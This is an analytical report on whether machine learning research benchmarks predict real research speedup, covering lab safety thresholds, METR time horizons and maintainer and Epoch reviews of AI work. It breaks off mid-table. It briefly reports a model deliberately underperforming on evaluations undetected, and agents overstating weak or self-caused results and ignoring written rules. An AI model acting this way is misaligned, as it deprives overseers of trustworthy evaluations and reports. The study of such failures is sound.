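# Whether machine learning research benchmarks predict real research acceleration

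## The question and the quantities involved

Machine learning research benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that resemble the daily work of people who build AI systems, such as finding the bug in a failed experiment or making a small language model train faster. AI laboratories, outside evaluators and forecasters run AI systems on these tasks and often read rising scores as a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. In early 2025, models were doing well on coding and research benchmarks, yet a randomised trial, which assigned access to AI by chance, found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. Models are far stronger now, but it is still unclear how well benchmark scores predict the speed of real research.

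An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a code editor and a terminal, that works through many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A task suite is a fixed set of research or engineering tasks for such agents, usually with automatic checks on the results. The score sums up those results in one number, but the units differ from suite to suite. Two of the suites in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model that the company released that September, show how much. One consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal research experiments. Astra scored 78.05% on it, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. In the other, the agent has to shorten the training time of a small language model on a single graphics processor, and the score is the fraction of the baseline time that it removes:

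score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A score of 75% would represent three-quarters of the bugs in the first suite, but a result slightly better than the best human's in the second.

Predictive validity, a term from educational and psychological testing, means how well a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test. The outcome here is real research speedup. A benchmark suite might predict only which of two agents helps researchers more. Predicting the size of the effect is much harder. A suite can rank two agents correctly without showing whether the better one raises a laboratory's output by 5% or by 50%. The ranking is enough for a laboratory choosing an agent for its staff, but anyone who wants to know whether AI has doubled the pace of progress needs the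 size of the effect. Estimating that from scores requires cases in which somebody measured both the scores and the speedup.

### From a score to the pace of progress

Getting from a benchmark score to faster research involves several quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is the score itself. The second is usable work, the share of an agent's output on real tasks that a researcher would accept and build on. Real tasks involve vague instructions, old code and colleagues' unwritten standards, most of which automatic checks leave out.

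Usable work contributes to researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total effective output, which some forecasters call serial labour acceleration. Uplift can be large on one task but small on the whole job. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They point out that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and cover the choice of ideas much less. They also doubt that benchmark results translate directly into productivity, given the friction of fitting AI into real work.

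Research speedup is the factor by which AI multiplies a laboratory's rate of research progress, with computing power held constant. It can fall short of researcher uplift because experiments need computers as well as people. A researcher who prepares experiments twice as fast may wait longer for a machine. The last quantity is the pace of capability progress, or how fast a laboratory's models improve, whatever the cause. More chips and staff raise it too, so a faster pace is not by itself evidence of a research speedup.

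This example uses a hypothetical laboratory and made-up figures to show how a large number at the start of this chain can shrink by the end.

| Quantity | Assumption | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The agent solves 80% of the coding tasks in a suite, so at face value a fifth of the work remains | 5 |
| Usable work | On the laboratory's own coding tasks, researchers accept 60% of the agent's output and redo the rest | 2.5 on coding, before any checking |
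| Researcher uplift | Coding used to take 50 of every 100 working hours. It now takes 20 hours of redoing and 10 of briefing and checking, and the other 50 hours stay as they were | 100 / 80 = 1.25 |
| Research speedup | With the same computers, research progress grows with the square root of effective labour | √1.25 ≈ 1.12 |
| Pace of capability progress | Half of the improvement in models comes from research and half from growing computing power, which the agent does not affect | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.12 = 1.06 |

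The naive estimate of a fivefold gain has fallen to 6%. Most of the reduction comes from the half of the job that the agent doesn't do and from the work that people have to redo, neither of which the score measures.

The same arithmetic can also produce a large jump. Suppose that a later agent scores 98% on the suite, takes on the whole job where its predecessor did only the coding, and does usable work 95% of the time, while briefing and checking still take a fifth of the original hours. A hundred hours of work now take 25. Researcher uplift is 4, research speedup is 2, and capability progress is 1.5 times as fast as it was without agents. The score rose by less than a quarter, but the gain in pace went from 6% to 50%. Agents could therefore become much more useful to a laboratory while their scores rise only slowly near the suite's maximum.

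This toy model leaves out some ways the effect could be larger. Agents can work overnight and in many copies at once, so researchers may take up projects they previously had no time for, which a count of time saved on existing tasks would miss. Agents can also save computing power. OpenAI chose debugging as a test partly because bugs in an experiment waste computing power as well as researchers' time, so an agent that finds them early could speed up research by more than the time saved alone would. The effect could also compound, as better models do more of the research that produces the next models. Chan and colleagues call the empirical evidence for this feedback loop limited, though they find the early signs suggestive. They expect at least some acceleration, even if shortages of computing power and difficulties with adoption dampen it.

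### Who relies on the inference

People rely on task scores largely because little else is public. According to Chan and colleagues, existing data on the automation of AI research consist primarily of capability benchmarks, yet major decisions depend on these data. Companies have to judge whether human review is keeping up with what agents produce. Policymakers have to decide what laboratories should report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and how to set regulatory thresholds that match the actual pace of automation. Forecasters need to know how far automation has progressed to estimate when AI research might run without people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028.

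The laboratories have tied commitments to the question through their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would call for stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes AI research among these capabilities because AI that accelerates AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. The frameworks also have influence outside the companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

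Evaluators also use this inference, often in the negative, concluding from poor performance that research has not been automated. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in the key domains.

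Low benchmark scores support safer predictions than high ones, because an agent that fails at clear, checkable tasks is unlikely to replace a research team. It may still speed the team up, though, and METR criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Low scores are also good evidence only if the agent was trying to do well. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the company found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection.

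### The laboratories' thresholds for AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet its threshold. One is that the company's models could do all the work of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic would have to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

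Doubling the rate of progress here means making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply, so two such years of progress in one would be a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic's policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In the invented laboratory above, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the pace of capability progress by about 21%, and researchers would have to become nine times as productive to double the pace.

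The February 2026 version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean progress in either capabilities or productivity. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the April revision specified that it meant capabilities, not productivity.

Anthropic does not name a task suite or a passing score for deciding whether a model has passed a threshold. It writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use, and it relies on arguments in published risk reports. Scores were already not enough to decide whether a model had passed an earlier, lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but conceded that ruling it out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

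The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels for machine learning research. A model reaches one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The company runs early-warning evaluations, which are meant to identify a model before it reaches either level.

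Task scores have a more formal role at OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but the Astra system card still applied the framework's levels that September. A model is "High" if its impact equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. This level is defined by researcher uplift and calls for stronger security controls.

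"Critical" means fully automated AI research, and at that level OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework's leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is a model producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A fivefold pace is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, although the two companies measure from different baselines.

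OpenAI starts with automated evaluations, which it describes as proxies for the threshold. Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance, set in advance, at which the model may have reached the capability in question. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results together with other evidence and can ask for a "deep dive", such as a study by outside experts. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action, whereas higher scores lead to further discussion.

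OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05% on the 41 research bugs, below the indicative threshold for High. Four other suites covered low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, small-scale training, the further training of existing models, and data science competitions. A debugging score does not directly measure whether a model amounts to a capable assistant for every researcher, so people have to judge that. Outsiders have had little part in that judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an internet forum, objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5.

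## What research task suites measure, and what their scores can say

In most research task suites, each task gives an agent written instructions, starting files and a machine to work on, and a program scores the result. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, presents seven such tasks, which METR designed to compare agents with human experts under equal conditions. In one, the agent has to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine that runs on a graphics processor. In another, it has to predict from small experiments how best to train a larger model. The agent starts from a supplied solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution by the designers scores 1.

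For comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours in total per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. These budgets could be split across several separate attempts, with only the best one counted. This helped the agents because, although most of their solutions scored close to 0, they submitted new ones over ten times as fast as the experts, and a few were excellent. OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each produced a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who tried the kernel task. Choosing the best of many attempts takes little work when a program can identify it, but otherwise a researcher has to read and test them all.

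OpenAI built two other early suites. MLE-bench (2024) reuses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The agent earns whatever medal its predictions would have won against the human entrants. At release, the best agent won at least bronze in 16.9% of the contests. In PaperBench (2025), the agent reads a machine learning paper and writes code from scratch to reproduce its results. The suite divides 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, and a language model grades the agent's work. At release, the best agent scored 21%.

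METR later added RE-Bench to the larger suite behind its time horizon estimates. By early 2026, that suite had few tasks left that models could not do. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's capacity for self-improvement in September 2026 still included data science contests but no longer included replicating papers.

### What the tasks leave out

Research task suites use tasks with a clear goal, feedback within minutes or hours, and scoring that requires no expert. Designers choose such tasks because they can run them cheaply on every new model and compare the results. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are smaller than real research engineering work and have clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops.

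Much of a researcher's work has none of these features. Suppose a change to a training method improves a small model by 0.3% in a single run. The researcher has to decide whether the gain is noise, whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether finding out is worth a week of the laboratory's computing time. If the change had failed, she would have to decide whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug. A task suite settles most of this in advance by specifying the quantity to improve and the budget. It also leaves out the choice of research question, which determines whether the answer has any value.

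A system can finish a research task without establishing a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research. Code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records that others would need to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. The clearest successes in the paper pair a language model with an automatic verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs. High suite scores are therefore good evidence about the parts of research that have a verifier, and weaker evidence about the rest.

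### How METR fits a time horizon

A medal rate of 16.9% and a replication score of 21% have no common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the time skilled people need to complete a task. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The time the model itself takes is not part of the calculation.

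The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure for the version with 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

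log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human needs for the task, in minutes. α reflects the model's strength, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With the invented values α = 5.4 and β = 0.6, the horizon is 2⁹ = 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours. The model would then succeed at 65% of tasks half that long and 35% of tasks twice that long.

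Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

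A horizon also applies only to a particular kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though they were growing at similar rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that because the software tasks are self-contained, a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time.

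### METR's update of November 2026

METR added the last point to its original plot, for Claude Mythos, in May 2026. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new tasks, many of them far longer than the old ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, publicly available models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. For this kind of work, experts had largely lost the lead over agents at longer time budgets that RE-Bench had recorded two years earlier.

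METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse on these. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

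Models were improving even at these tasks. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the staff's verdict only if the bar is lower than the standard they set for work they would use. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

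Designing an evaluation is much closer to choosing a research question than speeding up a kernel is. An agent that is superb at speeding up kernels and poor at designing evaluations could build a research team's evaluations quickly, but the team would still have to decide which ones were worth building. How developers train models may help explain the gap between these skills. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Task suites favour checkable work for the same reason, so their scores probably rise faster than models' ability across research as a whole.

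### Ranking models and measuring the gaps between them

Even when a suite covers the right work, a ten-point gain does not correspond to a fixed research speedup. OpenAI's test of training speed scores the share of training time removed, so going from 10% to 20% multiplies training speed by about 1.1, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. In OpenAI's debugging suite, a ten-point gain is about four more bugs out of 41, and its value depends on how much computing power each bug would have wasted.

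*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no current measure of AI capability shows how much more capable one system is than another. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but nobody would call them 50% better. Inferring the size of a difference from scores takes what Lewis calls two "hops", from the score to the thing tested and from the thing tested to what people care about. A ranking can be correct even if both hops are imprecise, but comparing the sizes of gaps requires both to be almost exact, as they are when a stopwatch measures how fast someone runs.

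Lewis argues that capability does not rise in proportion to time horizon, even though hours have a true zero, ten hours is twice five, and employers already pay for labour by the hour. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

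One way to avoid that conclusion is to count doublings instead of minutes. But Lewis finds that a doubling corresponds to about six percentage points of raw score on METR's suite, so counting doublings is largely the same as using the raw score, which the horizon was supposed to improve on. He suspects that the exponential curve comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Task length also depends on who does the task. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast on work from METR's own code as the people it hired to set the human times.

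His example relies on the intuition that one update cannot outweigh decades of progress. Someone who cares only about how much work an agent can take over might accept that it can. The unit still fails for research speedup, because the value of a longer horizon depends on how long a laboratory's tasks are. The table applies the curve above, with β still at 0.6, to two invented laboratories.

| Change in horizon | Success rate where every task takes 1 hour | Success rate where every task takes 16 hours |
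|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to 2 hours | 50% to 65% | 8% to 14% |
| 8 hours to 16 hours | 86% to 92% | 35% to 50% |

Each row shows one doubling. The first laboratory gains more from the earlier doubling and the second from the later one, not counting the time either would spend checking the agent's work.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal multiples of human time mean equal steps in difficulty for AI. They fitted the shape of the relationship to the data instead of assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line, so a doubling represents a roughly constant step in difficulty over most of the suite, which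 partly supports METR's unit. However, Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, and whether they do matters most for research speedup.

The mix of tasks in a suite can also distort a trend. METR's suite combines a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks. Lewis suggests that the longer tasks separate models more sharply, which could explain the apparent acceleration in 2024, when models moved from the short set to the longer one. He also points out that, oddly, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

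Lewis argues convincingly that researchers cannot read a speedup directly from a score or a horizon, but this does not rule out calibration. If researchers measured both the score and the actual speedup for a range of models, they could estimate the speedup of a new model whose score fell between the lowest and highest of those scores, even if the scale was uneven. They would have little basis for extending these estimates to higher-scoring models, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about.

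### What saturation takes away

A suite is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The tasks behind METR's first horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even an enlarged suite was soon saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Successes on long tasks put only a lower bound on a model's horizon, so an upper bound requires failures, and few tasks remained that Opus 4.6 could not do. The human times for those few tasks were also more likely to be guesses.

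The interval was so wide that the estimate was a poor guide to the trend. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. In November, METR found a horizon of 27 hours on its new tasks, close to her January forecast.

The upper end of the interval matters most for safety decisions. When models failed most long tasks, an evaluator could argue that they were unable to automate research. Anthropic used its evaluations to rule out full automation of entry-level research by earlier models, but Opus 4.6 saturated them, so the company relied instead on a survey of 16 of its researchers. A saturated suite still puts a lower bound on what a model can do, but no longer an upper bound. Longer tasks can restore the upper bound for a time, but they take increasing amounts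 of specialist work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, and at the current pace horizons would double again in under four months. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way beyond the present range of about 30 hours, which the best public models have nearly reached.

Models still fail at the judgement tasks, so these tasks provide another kind of limit. But people have to grade the answers, so this limit depends on the graders' standards and is harder for others to reproduce.

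## Whether work that passes automatic checks is good enough to use

When an agent fixes a bug, tests can confirm that the program gives the right output in the cases they cover. The code's maintainers also want the fix to leave other features intact, follow the project's conventions and make sense to whoever has to change it next. A fix can pass every test and still need an hour of rewriting, and a score based on those tests doesn't include that time.

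### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems that users and developers reported in 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch, or set of code changes, and passes if the patch satisfies tests from the fix that the project adopted. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed 95 of the problems, in three of the projects, and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between 2024 and 2025.

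The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any other contribution, and METR did not tell them which came from AI. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted years before. They accepted only 68%, although they judged the 47 patches to be, on average, 90% of the way to being acceptable. Reviewers evidently differ over the last details. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

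Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the pass rate with the adjustment and 35 points below it without. Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

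Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a patch to validate one specific change, so the tests may fail a valid solution that takes a different approach. This seems to have mattered little in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem.

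METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. The patches were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier review of agent work on tasks from its developer trial.

An invented example shows what such a gap does to a headline score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 coding tasks for a research team and passes the tests on 90 of them, and the researchers would accept 60% of the patches that pass:

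usable rate = pass rate × share of passing work accepted = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

Of the 100 patches, 90 pass the tests but only 54 are usable. The tests catch 10 of the 46 bad patches, and a researcher has to read all 90 that pass to find the other 36. Suppose the next version of the agent writes 96 patches that pass, but its code is messier, so researchers accept only half of them. Its score rises by six points, while its usable rate falls from 54% to 48%.

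METR's data suggest that the ratio of acceptance rate to pass rate differs between models. If so, forecasters can't accurately estimate acceptance by multiplying every model's pass rate by the same fraction. METR calculated two time horizons for each model from the same patches, one counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests, the other if a maintainer accepted it.

| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
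|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 had the second-longest horizon of the five models when measured by the tests, but it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest and weakest model, when measured by the maintainers' decisions. METR found that GPT-5's code quality, which the tests did not measure, was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. The individual figures are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them, so a difference of a few minutes in the last column may be noise. The overall drop from the middle column to the last is much too large to be noise, and METR considers it the most robust result of this analysis.

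### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Much of what a research organisation produces has no automatic tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried judging AI work more directly, by whether it would accept the same work from an employee. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the three tasks it began with in February 2026. In one, the coding agent Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article and revised it twice in response to about forty comments. The researcher who had set the task still thought it would be easier to start from scratch.

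By October the test had grown to 11 tasks for six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against a rubric listing what they would expect from a person doing the job. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

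Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not put the models 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier items on the list. If a person had submitted any of these outputs, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set those models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run to completion and produced a result would have passed it.

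Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, yet the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

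Predicting the quality of the two models' work from the index alone would have given the same figure for both. The best single guess, 73.5%, would have been wrong by 8.5 percentage points for each. In the previous month's results, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two tied on Epoch's tasks.

An overall index can hide differences between fields. Lee found, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, that at its release Astra led Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch's tasks involve a lot of coding and data analysis, so a weakness there could lower a model's score. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 had the same advantage in software and only tied with Astra in October.

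A different set of tasks can also reverse the order. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and AI self-improvement, whereas Epoch's staff favor the other model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call Astra bad at software engineering.

The 17-point gap comes from a small number of tasks, graded by the people who set them. If the November round had 11 tasks, as the previous one did, the gap could come from just two on which Fable 5.2 got nearly full marks and Astra almost none. Both models are also at the very top of the index, with values so close that they give little basis for a prediction. The index probably does better over a wider range. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and which trail the leaders on benchmarks, struggled in October even with Epoch's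 well-defined tasks. So benchmark results may be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but still be a poor guide to which leading model does more usable work, or how much more.

### Open-ended research

A whole research project is the hardest work to check automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for such a conference. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to AI models, further credit for graphics processors and full access to the web. The original papers' findings were not yet online, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then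 graded the agents' papers as reviewers would.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors took. They then tested their ideas on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

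In this case, the agents had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, who never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. The agents also ignored explicit rules about the length of the paper and the time to spend exploring ideas.

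Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The agents had only six days for problems that the human researchers had worked on for months. But time and money do not seem to have limited the agents, because they finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credit for AI models unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

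Even when agents are given the question and the method, running the experiments is often not enough to establish the result. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 recent NeurIPS papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers released with code, data and a trained model, while the best rate for papers without code was 15%. The most common mistake was to implement the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that failed had used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so they tended to stop early.

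In principle, a second language model could review the work automatically in place of a colleague. So far, such reviewers have rated papers too highly. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of 45 papers by autonomous research systems in which an automated review accepted ten. Human reviewers of those ten reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. In another study they cite, language models gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave the same papers 3.8. Epoch found a related problem in November, when models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

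### Whether the gap closes

Clearer instructions might fix some of these problems, but probably not all of them. An agent told only to write a patch that passes a benchmark's tests has no reason to attend to style, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality. That is plausible for requirements that somebody can write down as a rule and the agent can check for itself. But Epoch gave the models many examples of its house style, and Fable 5.1 still drew a cluttered chart where a human designer produced a simple one. The research agents also broke rules that they had in writing. More importantly, no list of requirements would have told them which experiment could settle their question, since finding that out was the task.

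Better models are a stronger reason to expect the gap to shrink. In METR's study, Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its rejected patches failed only on code quality, where the older model would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. On Epoch's tasks, the score of Anthropic's leading model rose 17 points between October and November, but OpenAI's new model scored the same 65% as its predecessor, so a new release does not guarantee more usable work.

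Nobody has yet shown whether the gap between benchmark scores and usable work is narrowing. Pass rates in METR's study rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, which would mean the gap is widening, but the estimate is fragile. It falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at release are included. In one of the three projects, the gap narrowed. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

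RECLAIM compares agents at a single point in time and finds that stronger agents got further than weaker ones but did not fully reproduce papers much more often. On papers that required the agent to train the model itself, the strongest agent got at least a partial result 67% of the time and the weakest 27%. Full reproduction rates varied much less, from 15% to 27% across the four agents. However, none of the four used a top model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the pattern may not hold for the agents those companies use in their own research.

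For some tasks the gap has already closed. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do also lowers the average score, so the score will understate how much work Epoch has been able to hand over. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models reach the full standard on each. Until then, a person still has to find and correct the mistakes.

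## How reliable an agent must be before delegating saves time

Delegating a task means handing all of it to an agent and checking only the result. This can save time even if the agent often fails, because briefing an agent and checking its work usually take less time than doing the task. Suppose a researcher would need h hours to do a task herself. Specifying it for the agent takes her s hours, and checking the result takes v hours. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails she does the task from scratch:

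expected time = s + v + (1 − p)h

Delegation pays when this is less than h, which means:

p > (s + v) / h

If an eight-hour task takes half an hour to specify and an hour to check, delegating it saves time on average only when the agent's success rate is above 1.5 / 8, or about 19%.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's expected hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
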